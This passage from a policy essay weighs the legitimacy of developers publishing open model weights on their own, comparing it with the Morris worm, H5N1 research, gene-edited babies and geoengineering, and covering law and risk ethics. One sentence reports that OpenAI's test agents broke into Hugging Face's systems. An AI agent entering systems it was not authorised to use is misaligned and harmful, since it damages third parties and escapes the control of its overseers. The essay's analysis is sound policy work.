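That threshold measures the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is, and an efficient developer can stay below it. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each fragment of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, the model underneath R1, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or a third of the threshold. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the stricter category if it judges the model capable enough.

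Even in that category, the developer does not need permission before it publishes. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. But a company that has published weights can only take down its own copy. For open models, the law is therefore useful for what it requires before release, and at that stage the developer is still judging its own work.

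### American policy

US federal law leaves the decision to release a model almost entirely to its developer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. A developer can ask whether its model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

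The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems, so a model that was very good at biology but unremarkable at hacking might never qualify.

On 4 August officials showed AI companies their framework, which exempted open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. But *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry they might include open models later. The White House has no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders can't check how it defines an open model.

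The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because a month of testing before launch is most valuable for the models it covers, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. The framework is also voluntary, so it would not have bound Moonshot even without the exemption.

Export controls have a similar gap. Officials used them in June to restrict two closed models, but American export rules generally don't cover information that its owner has made freely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The Commerce Department never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026.

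The rule that replaced it deals with chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first went on sale in 2022. The rule may slow the training of a successor to K3, but it doesn't affect K3 itself.

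People who misuse a model can still face prosecution. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Robert Morris was convicted. But that offence requires access to somebody else's computer, which a developer does not gain just by publishing weights.

Congress has considered going further. A bill to impose sanctions advanced in late July, according to AI Central. An older proposal, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse.

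The administration's position may change sooner. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering requiring incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He has also warned that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes once developers release them (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Requiring developers to report incidents would reveal less about open models than about closed ones, because a developer often won't know that an incident involved its open weights.

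## How far open-weight release resembles the five cases

Unlike the developer of an open model, Morris knew within hours that his program was causing trouble. The table compares the six cases on how quickly the actor learns of trouble and on other features. It lists small balloon launches into the stratosphere separately from a programme large enough to cool the planet.

| | Morris worm | H5N1 papers | Iron off Haida Gwaii | Gene-edited babies | Stratospheric releases | Open-weight release |
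|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Many skilled programmers | A few specialised laboratories | Anyone with a boat and enough money | Many laboratories, with a fertility clinic's help | Almost anyone for balloons; about ten countries for real cooling | A few developers for the best models; more for weaker ones |
| Cost | A student's time | Research grants | About $2.5 million | Laboratory and clinic costs | Small for balloons; huge for a fleet of aircraft | Very high to train; almost nothing to publish |
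| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, within days | No, once in print | No, but the bloom faded within months | No | Particles fall out within a year or two | No |
| How soon others notice | Within hours | Before publication | Within months | After the birth | Quickly, if the company advertises | The release at once; misuse late or never |
| Who is exposed | Users of connected computers | Potentially everyone | People and wildlife that depend on the North Pacific | Three children and their descendants | Hardly anyone now; everyone at scale | Potentially everyone |
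| Who benefits | Hardly anyone | Flu researchers; perhaps health agencies | The village, if it sold credits; perhaps fishers | Perhaps the parents, through fertility treatment | The company; many people, if cooling worked | The developer and a great many users |
| Where harm comes from | The act itself | A laboratory accident, or later readers | The act itself | The act itself | The act itself, at scale | Mostly later users |

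The bottom row shows the biggest difference between open weights and the five cases. Morris's worm clogged computers without anyone else's help, and He Jiankui's edits were risky for the children whatever other people did afterwards. Published weights mostly do harm only if someone downloads and misuses them. A developer can therefore release a model exactly as planned and still make an attack possible.

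### The closest matches

The H5N1 papers are the closest match to open-weight release when the concern is harm by later users. With both, some people worry that a stranger will misuse something that nobody can withdraw, while others want the same material for defence. But a paper on bird flu is of little use to anyone without a laboratory and the training to follow it. A model can explain the steps and answer questions about them, and its users can train it further.

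They do need hardware to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is more than most people own, but the larger version of gpt-oss runs on one.

The worm is the closest case in how it spread, because copying a program takes almost no effort and its author can't recall the copies. But people choose to download weights, whereas the worm copied itself, and a copy of the weights on a private disk doesn't slow anyone's computer or otherwise draw attention. Repairs are also less useful for open weights, because someone who has removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install better ones, while most administrators in 1988 wanted the fix for the worm.

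Make Sunsets is the closest case for a business working in a legal gap. It needed no approval to launch its balloons, and American law similarly lets developers decide whether to publish a model. But the dispute about the balloons is mostly about the precedent they set, whereas some open models are already capable enough that the next release matters for its direct effects.

The stratospheric sulphur case is a poor guide to what happens if governments wait to act on open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral about banning such models, predicts that governments will act after the first serious harm. It argues that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so the first disaster should be small enough to serve as a warning. Waiting for a warning would work well for sulphur, which falls out of the air once people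 stop releasing it, but a ban on open weights would leave every earlier model in circulation. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models published by then are still weak, and the essay concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first.

### A product with everyday users

Large numbers of people use open models at work, which was not true of anything the five earlier acts produced. A restriction would therefore burden start-ups, universities and public bodies that have done nothing risky, whereas stopping the Ocean Pearl would have disappointed one village and a few investors.

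Releases are also public and frequent. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it through a hosted service immediately, but published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 came out on the day they were announced. An interval like Moonshot's lets outsiders test a model while the company can still withhold the weights. He Jiankui's critics had no such chance, because most of them learned of the twins after the birth.

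Governments have encouraged open models too. According to Commey, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports them, and a Chinese plan from the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. The nearest parallel is the bird flu research, which the US government asked for and funded. Official support makes a release less unilateral in spirit, but a general policy favouring openness doesn't mean that anyone has examined a particular model.

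Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Commey cautions that nobody repeated the investigation with a different model, so it isn't clear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. He also suggests that organisations responsible for vital services could keep a vetted model on their own machines without its developer publishing it. That would give those organisations what Hugging Face needed, but only if they had arranged it beforehand.

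### If someone else would publish anyway

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing, as Shevlane and Dafoe observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Suppose that if one developer held back a dangerous open-weight model, another would release an equivalent one *m* months later. Applied to open weights, this argument implies that the first developer's release adds only *m* months in which people can misuse such a model, because most of the risk would have come anyway.

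Suppose the model stays dangerous for five years, and each month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe over the five years is about 5.8%. If a rival would have published a similar model six months later, the first release accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of that. This is a tenth of the total, but still a large risk to impose on people who had no say.

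The result also depends heavily on how sure the developer is that its rival will publish too. If there is a 90% chance that the rival follows after six months and a 10% chance that nobody ever does, the expected extra exposure is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60, or 11.4 months, nearly double the six months if the rival were certain to follow.

Several observations suggest that *m* is often short. *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) notes that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI had previewed it. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, expects a handful of developers to match any new system within months. But R1's lag was between a closed model and an open one, and whether an open release was replaceable depends on how soon the next open model of similar ability follows. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published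 models comparable to gpt-oss within weeks, without presenting comparable safety tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 has likewise overtaken GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model at hacking.

Falling training costs should further shorten the lag for any fixed level of ability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given standard would fall about a thousandfold in five years. The best models may remain expensive, but many more groups would be able to afford capabilities that only the leaders have today.

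OpenAI made a related comparison when it tested gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even after extra training in biology, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On most of those tests, some existing open model scored as well as the ordinary gpt-oss or nearly so. The comparison was cautious because OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same extra training.

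That comparison still covered only one date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a model with existing ones at release doesn't show how much harm it could cause later, since further training can weaken its safeguards. Models with similar scores also aren't always equally available, because some cost much more to use. Commey cites estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that one long hacking exercise would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model of similar ability could let many more people carry out attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

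### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose ten developers could each publish the dangerous model from the earlier example, and each correctly says that if it held back, another would publish six months later. One publishes and adds six months of exposure. The other nine then publish too, but add nothing because the model is already public. The ten developers' separate contributions total six months, yet the public faces five years of exposure. On this way of counting, no developer is responsible for the other four and a half years, though the ten could have prevented them by all holding back.

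For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the likelihood that a colleague will publish, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They still allow for the chance that attackers will discover the same thing by themselves, since no agreement among researchers could prevent that.

Their rule is right for a profession that can agree on its conduct, as flu researchers did when they paused in 2012. It fits less well when one developer cannot influence the next. An American company that withholds a model for the good of the field may see a Chinese competitor publish an equivalent. The argument from replaceable actors is then a fair account of what one company's restraint would achieve. But it is a weak reason for governments to leave releases alone, because a law or an agreement can bind several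 developers at once.

Developers' own choices can also change *m*. Publishing weights lets competitors study and build on them, which may bring the next model sooner. Holding back might encourage others to wait, or it might leave a gap in the market that someone hurries to fill. A careful developer's release may draw ordinary customers away from a less careful developer's model, but an attacker can still pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

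### What defenders can do with a delay

Some months of exposure can be more dangerous than others, because people can repair weaknesses over time. Suppose defenders using a closed model could repair the main weaknesses in six months, before an equivalent open model appeared. An open release on the first day would instead expose them while they were most vulnerable. Those six months could account for most of the avoidable harm, even if the model stayed public for years.

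In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls such delays "adaptation buffers" and thinks using them well is more realistic than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for preparing society, because limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

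The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

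Some actors would wait longer than others for a substitute if the weights weren't released. In Commey's model, an actor who can't download the weights has some chance each year of getting a substitute, for instance by stealing a model or using a foreign one. With his illustrative numbers, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking one after a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would therefore help the defender somewhat more than the sophisticated attacker. But amateur attackers would gain nearly the full benefit of the released model, because they have almost no other way to get one.

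### Attackers and defenders in software and biology

Shevlane and Dafoe showed that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders varies by field. It depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they could use it, whether a defence exists, and how easily that defence would reach everyone who needs it. They expected publication to make the most difference to people skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. For model weights, that group includes anyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

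On these questions, the case for publishing is stronger in software than in biology, as it was in the dispute over the open-weights letter. Attackers can often find a software flaw independently, and many computers install the fix automatically. But there is still no vaccine for HIV, and publishing how to make a virus that nobody can vaccinate against may help an attacker without giving anyone a usable defence. Locks are somewhere in between. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

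Shevlane and Dafoe wrote soon after the GPT-2 dispute, when several researchers had used arguments from computer security to defend publishing language models. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments applied poorly to AI because it is often used to exploit social habits, which are harder to fix than code. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update could stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant share of cases, more often than disclosing software flaws does.

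AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, so the field where the case for openness was strongest is now one of the main places where people fear misuse. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, question whether that case still holds. They model a race between an attacker and a defender, each of whom can attempt one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from a published repair. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and send out a repair, and wait about nine more weeks for everybody to install it. A better AI model speeds up most of these steps, but not the final wait.

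Their estimates imply that with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an attacker working independently would take about 39 weeks on average to prepare an exploit, and a defender about 35 weeks to release a fix. With Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview, the attacker would need about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. In the full model, attacks become more frequent as both sides get better tools, while the defender is hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders 24 weeks early cuts the attack rate by about a fifth compared with releasing it to both sides at once.

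The direction of this result is more believable than the numbers. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how fast each side works, so they took estimates from five simulated experts, all run on the same language model. Mozilla's experience offers some support for the direction, since it reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. But Mozilla is a capable organisation that had a head start, and many others install fixes slowly or not at all.

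Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't get an equivalent model during the head start. Commey drops that assumption and calculates the chance that defenders finish first. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers take about a year to find a substitute, a year of exclusive access gives defenders roughly a 70% chance. If attackers need only six months, which is closer to AISI's figure for the lag between closed and open models, the chance drops to about 55%. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the chance is 11%, and a longer head start would barely improve it. Nobody has measured these speeds for real attackers and defenders, so the calculation mainly shows that a promised head start means little without evidence that defenders are using it.

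Both models suit software better than biology. A government could use a few months' warning to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. If a model could really help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a six-month delay by one developer would leave most of the danger in place. Reducing the danger much further would require every developer that could build such a model to keep that ability out of the models it publishes.

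## Which objections to acting alone hold up

A developer might prove that its model adds almost no danger and still face the complaint that the choice wasn't its to make. Critics in the five earlier cases meant several things by this. Some said that the people at risk had never agreed to bear it, or that the actor had avoided an existing review. Others complained that the actor had hidden or misdescribed the act, stood to gain from it, or set a precedent. An act can deserve only some of these complaints. Morris hid what he did, but he had no obvious profit to make and no reviewer to avoid.

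The table gives a rough verdict on whether critics raised each objection and whether the facts support it.

| | No consent | Review bypassed | Hidden or misdescribed | Self-interest | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Raised; supported | No review existed | Raised; supported | No clear gain | Not a main complaint |
| H5N1 papers | Raised; supported | Review took place but largely missed misuse | Raised about one-sided briefings; disputed | Raised; partly supported | Not a main complaint |
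| Iron off Haida Gwaii | Raised; supported outside Old Massett | Raised; probably supported, but no court ruled | Raised about George's claims; unproven | Supported, since the backers planned to sell credits | Not a main complaint |
| Gene-edited babies | Raised; supported | Raised; supported | Raised; supported | Raised; supported | Raised; no further births confirmed |
| Make Sunsets | Raised; weak at this scale | No approval was necessary | Raised about the credits; supported | Raised; supported | The main complaint; little evidence yet |
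| Open-weight release | Strong for dangerous models | Depends on the law | Usually fails | Strong | Moderate |

### Asking everyone affected

The consent objection draws on the idea, natural to most people, that they should have a say in decisions that seriously affect their lives. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Warren (2017) notes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that it often conflicts with the usual view that democratic votes belong to the people of a particular territory.

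It's hard to work out who is affected by a decision, because that depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin therefore proposed giving a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepted in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that this would ideally mean everyone in the world voting on everything. He thinks it does no harm to include people with nothing at stake, because people who vote only on their interests would then vote at random and their votes would cancel out. That seems doubtful for gene editing, because many people who will never use it have firm views on it.

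So if a risk really is global, then under the principle a developer has to ask the whole world, which it can't do. Goodin concedes that a worldwide vote may be politically impossible, but we can still use his principle to judge roughly how far a real decision falls short. Only eighteen people, all members of an American board, voted on whether to publish Fouchier's paper.

Some of the people affected don't exist yet. Goodin suggests that guardians could speak for them, as parents do for young children. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that present decisions can affect people several generations from now, so he thinks the all-affected principle holds even though they can't vote. Neither argument supports He Jiankui, because the children whose genes he edited were not distant descendants, and he had misled their parents, who were their natural guardians.

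### When people may expose others to risk

Defenders of unilateral acts point out that ordinary innovation also imposes risks on people without asking them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it. If everyone actually had to consent, any resident of a town could forbid the others to drive there, and people would block one another until they had "a society of stalemates". So the defenders are right that consent can't mean permission from every individual.

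Hansson then tests several weaker rules. If a risk were acceptable whenever total benefits exceeded total harm, a factory could make its neighbours ill as long as people elsewhere gained enough. If each exposed person had to benefit from each risk, driving would be forbidden again, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

Hansson's solution is an exchange of risks and benefits. People put up with other people's driving because they may drive too, and someone who lives near one factory may use the products of another. But a society could arrange such an exchange and still give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that gained very little from it. Hansson therefore also requires fairness, and concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

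The worm clearly fails this test, because the owners of the computers got almost nothing in return. The edits to the twins also fail, because the girls bore the risk for a benefit they hardly needed. Publishing the bird flu papers comes closer, but to pass, it would have had to help the countries that supplied virus samples, such as Indonesia.

Open-weight release does fairly well here, because many of the people who bear the risk can also use the model. But people can often benefit from a tool without having it themselves. *Democratising AI* gives the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. Anyone can take the medicines it discovers, even if only a few researchers run it.

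Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophes. In one of Hansson's examples, a seat-belt law is expected to reduce road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. There are enough accidents for good and bad luck to even out, so the law really will save about 100 people a year. Luck doesn't even out over a single engineered pandemic, so a developer can't justify a small chance of one just by showing that the release would do good on average.

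### Releases as experiments on society

A new technology's effects often become clear only after people start using it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) therefore treats its introduction as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that, without better safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

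Medical researchers need their subjects' informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this rule works badly for technology. A project's organisers often can't identify everyone it might affect, and one person's refusal would stop the project however useful it was. When a technology is very new, nobody has the information people would need to decide.

Van de Poel instead proposes sixteen conditions, derived from the principles behind codes of medical research. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people subject to it should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. The organisers should first use every reasonable safer way to learn about the risks, then scale up gradually while watching for harm. They should be able to stop the experiment, and they should share its risks and benefits fairly and reverse any harm or compensate for it.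 Van de Poel offers these conditions as a framework for argument, so a project that fails one isn't automatically unacceptable.

Open-weight releases do badly on the conditions of monitoring, stopping and reversing harm, all of which are easier with a hosted service. They do better on avoiding lock-in, because users don't have to depend on one supplier. A developer can also scale up gradually, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages.

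Open and hosted models usually lack approval from a democratically legitimate body. People cannot really withdraw from either kind, because someone who refuses to use a chatbot still lives among people who use one.

### How far Old Massett's vote reached

Old Massett's members voted to put money into the iron project, so it had some democratic support. Goodin describes and rejects a communitarian view on which we take existing communities as given and consider only how they make decisions among themselves. On that view, the village acted democratically. Goodin objects that the view gives us no grounds for criticising a community that denies women or the working class a vote. It would also give us no grounds for criticising a village that left out everyone else on the coast.

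Perhaps the villagers deserved a larger say because they had more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to weight votes, including in proportion to how much the decision affects each person. Suppose that 700 villagers each had twenty times as much at stake as each of 50,000 other people who depended on those waters. The village would have the equivalent of 14,000 votes out of 64,000. Even if all the villagers voted the same way, they would still need about 36% of the outsiders to form a majority.

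Another proposal they examine, from Goodin and Tanasoca, gives each person the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. The villagers could have used much of theirs on the decision about the iron, and so could anyone else who cared about the ocean.

Old Massett could reasonably answer that nobody had asked the village before burning the fuel that warmed its climate. By Hansson's test, the exchange of risks may already have been unfair to the village. But any such unfairness gave it a claim against the people who had caused the warming, and the other Haida communities that objected to the iron were not mainly responsible for that.

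A local vote can authorise spending the village's money and taking local risks, but not imposing risks on people elsewhere. The vote did make the release less arbitrary than Morris's. The lack of wider consent was probably a modest wrong, since the bloom faded within months and nobody has shown that it did any damage. A national government that approved a dangerous open-weight release would also lack consent from the people outside its borders who bore the risk. It would represent more voters than Old Massett did, but much more would be at stake.

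### When there was nobody to ask

He Jiankui bypassed an ethical review that he knew he needed. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation probably bypassed one too, although it maintained that its work was lawful research. The objection to bypassing review is much weaker in the other three cases, because Morris and Make Sunsets had no approval to seek and the bird flu researchers had official backing.

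An actor who had nobody to ask has a good answer to the charge of bypassing review. But having nobody to ask doesn't show that the people at risk consented, or that the actor had to go ahead. Morris had no clear guidance about reporting security flaws, but he could have kept quiet about them instead of releasing a worm.

Existing reviewers often had weak claims to legitimacy. The bird flu papers went before an American board run by the research's funder and a WHO meeting made up mostly of flu researchers. *Democratising AI* describes legitimacy as acceptance that a decision was fair and well considered, even among people who dislike the result, and neither body clearly achieved that. An actor may fairly argue that such a body shouldn't have the final word. But a lone scientist or company usually represents even fewer people, so a flawed review is a reason to seek a better one rather than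 act alone.

Whether a developer bypasses review by publishing weights depends on where it operates and how powerful the model is. American federal law does not require approval before publication, so a company that publishes there without asking has not bypassed any review. The objection would apply to a company that ignored its duties under the EU's AI Act. It would also apply, though less strongly, to a company that lobbied to prevent any review and then defended itself by saying that none existed.

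### Secrecy

Deception is the hardest of the five to excuse, because it takes away other people's chance to object. The usual replies don't help much. The lack of a suitable reviewer, for example, doesn't justify forging a certificate from one. Deceiving the authorities can be right when they are the source of the danger, as when Harriet Tubman secretly led people out of slavery, but none of the five cases comes close to that.

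A public act can also mislead people. Make Sunsets advertises its launches, but *Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance* (Surprise, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) says that the company's business rests on doubtful assumptions and unverified claims. Customers know that they are paying for sulphur, but they don't know how much warming it will offset.

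The secrecy objection usually fails against open weights, because a developer that wants people to download a model has to announce it. The developer could still misreport its safety tests, or publish so little about them that outsiders have to take its word, as Özcan and colleagues complain. The objection applies more naturally to closed development, since a company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before the public learns it exists.

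### Who gains and who bears the risk

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. The same person can have more than one role, and the paper looks for combinations that cause ethical problems. One is a person who decides and benefits while somebody else bears the danger. He Jiankui fits that description almost perfectly. Old Massett's members decided, hoped to benefit and bore some of the risk, which makes their vote easier to defend, even though others exposed to the risk had no say.

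AI developers would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they would bear so little of the total harm that concern for their own safety may not make them careful. Suppose that a release earns a company $1 billion and has an expected cost of $10 billion, spread evenly over eight billion people. The company's 5,000 employees would together bear about $6,250 of that cost. They could know these figures exactly and still gain by going ahead.

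*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who denied after the release of Llama 3 that Meta published models because "we are, like, altruistic". He wanted more people to use them because that would help Meta improve them. Since Meta stood to gain from the release, somebody who doesn't share its profits needs to check its judgement of the risks. Meta's motive doesn't mean that the release was harmful, and plenty of useful products exist because someone hoped to profit.

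Competition makes this worse. *Democratising AI* compares AI companies with BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and predicts that rivalry and money will tempt developers into rash decisions too. In geoengineering, Surprise and colleagues similarly regard Make Sunsets as a predictable product of climate policies that rely on markets and private investment. They mention several companies that planned to sell credits for fertilising the ocean long before Make Sunsets existed. If they are right, blaming one greedy founder misses most of the problem, because the same incentives will lead others to do the same.

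### Can a harmless act be illegitimate?

Make Sunsets' balloons release so little gas that they can't plausibly hurt anyone through the climate. The company can't defend them merely by saying that nobody could measure the effect. Hansson argues that harm can matter even if nobody can detect it. He imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. This would cause about five extra cases, but no study could distinguish them from chance. But there is good reason to think the balloons' effect is negligible as well as undetectable.

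*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) gives another reason to object to an act that does no damage. It discusses trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where one resident complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The protesters were not physically harmed, but the paper argues that the company could still wrong them because their safety depended on its unchecked decisions. The paper compares this to slavery under a kind master, who leaves the enslaved person alone but could interfere at any time.

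This argument doesn't fit Make Sunsets very well at its present size, because nobody's safety depends on a few kilograms of sulphur. It would fit a company large enough to change the climate. But by launching its balloons, Make Sunsets claims a right to start changing the climate. A landowner who moved a boundary fence by a centimetre would take almost nothing from his neighbour, but the neighbour would have good reason to object before the landowner moved it again. So an act too small to harm anyone can still be illegitimate, though in a minor way, and mainly because of what the actor claims a right to do next.

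So far there is little evidence that the balloons have made others much more likely to follow. Imitation alone wouldn't achieve much either, since reaching a million tonnes would take five million companies, each releasing as much as Make Sunsets claims to have released in total. A formal standard might have mattered more. Surprise and colleagues report that in 2018 two American certification companies proposed an international standard that could have supported a trade in cooling. Critics, mostly European, feared that it would make such projects respectable, and the standard ended up as a technical document that gave no advice.

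Acts that cause outrage can also set a precedent against repeating them. China made implanting edited embryos a crime after the twins were born, and several American states banned geoengineering after the balloons. Precedent is a more serious worry with open weights because most releases cause no outrage, and each one raises the baseline for the next. Good precedents seem to spread less reliably, since the rivals that soon matched gpt-oss didn't present comparable safety tests.

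### Forbidding is also a choice made for others

People who block an action impose the consequences of blocking it on everyone else. In *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies*, Simmens (2026) sent a climate mailing list the summary of a study that found eight grounds for opposing solar geoengineering. They included its risks, its failure to address the causes of climate change, and what critics see as unjust power and hubris. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist on the list, replied that opponents rarely accept responsibility for what will happen if nobody tries it.

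He has a point. If cooling would have prevented deadly heatwaves, the people who died could not have consented to the decision not to cool either. A decision to wait can be reversed by acting later, but some of the harm may be permanent by then. The same applies to withholding an AI model that would have helped doctors or defenders.

But exposing people to a danger differs somewhat from declining to help them. Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk, and hardly anyone has a similar right to a company's model weights. A developer therefore needs less justification for keeping its own model private than for publishing a dangerous one. A government that forbids publication needs more justification than a developer that keeps its own model private, because it also restricts developers and users who are willing to take part.

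Withholding may not achieve much, either. *Democratising AI* describes how Google researchers published a technique for making images in a chosen style but kept back the code, citing the danger of misleading pictures. Eleven days later, somebody else had reproduced the method and published it, so withholding the code prevented little, though it also imposed little on anyone.

### The case against hosted models

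Consent and self-interest weigh most heavily as objections to open-weight release, but both also apply to companies that keep their models closed. Nobody outside those companies voted on their products. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when the agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A company that sells access also profits from judging its own model safe, and it gains further if the public distrusts open competitors.

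There is also no agreed standard of acceptable risk for either kind of developer to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the question of how much risk is acceptable among the field's unsolved problems and says that affected members of the public should help to answer it. Until they do, developers largely set their own limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that closed development can hide faults that would affect whole societies, much as hidden faults in medical AI affect groups of patients.

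Supporters of open weights see publication as the remedy. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". *Democratising AI* points out that he was defending a way to spread control but did not say who should decide whether to spread it. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) calls even open models "currently undemocratic" because people who build on them inherit the developer's choices about data and design.

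Maheshwari and Nyholm's worry about unchecked power applies whether a company hosts a model or publishes its weights. If the company hosts the model, customers depend on the company, but a government can at least order it to stop. Publishing the weights frees customers from that dependence but leaves everyone else depending on the restraint of strangers who have downloaded a copy.

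## Which institutional responses worked, and what they would mean for open weights

Institutions can reduce how much people have to rely on strangers' restraint, but only if they act in time and have some power over those strangers. DARPA announced CERT less than five weeks after the Morris worm. More than thirteen years after the iron release off Haida Gwaii, the treaty amendment that governments adopted afterward is still not in force. Each delay in the table runs from the act or from when it became known.

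| Response | Delay | Whom it reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing response team (CERT) | 12 days to agree on it, 34 to announce it | Any site that wanted help | Many more worms, but better-organised repairs |
| Professional sanctions | Two months for He Jiankui, about six for Morris | People with a post or a degree to lose | No known repeat by either man |
| Advice to journals on H5N1 | Under six weeks, reversed four months later | Two journals and their authors | Both papers appeared in full |
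| Voluntary moratorium on H5N1 work | About four months | Flu researchers who agreed to it | It held for about a year, then work resumed |
| Criminal law | 13 months to sentence He Jiankui, 18 to sentence Morris | People the police can find and arrest | Many more worms; no confirmed births from edited embryos |
| Conditions on public funding | Six months for the first rules, three years for a pause, nearly fifteen for a ban | Scientists and institutions with federal money | A company paid for the horsepox synthesis |
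| Reporting duty for weather modification | None, since the law dates from 1972 | Operators who had heard of it | Some 200 balloons |
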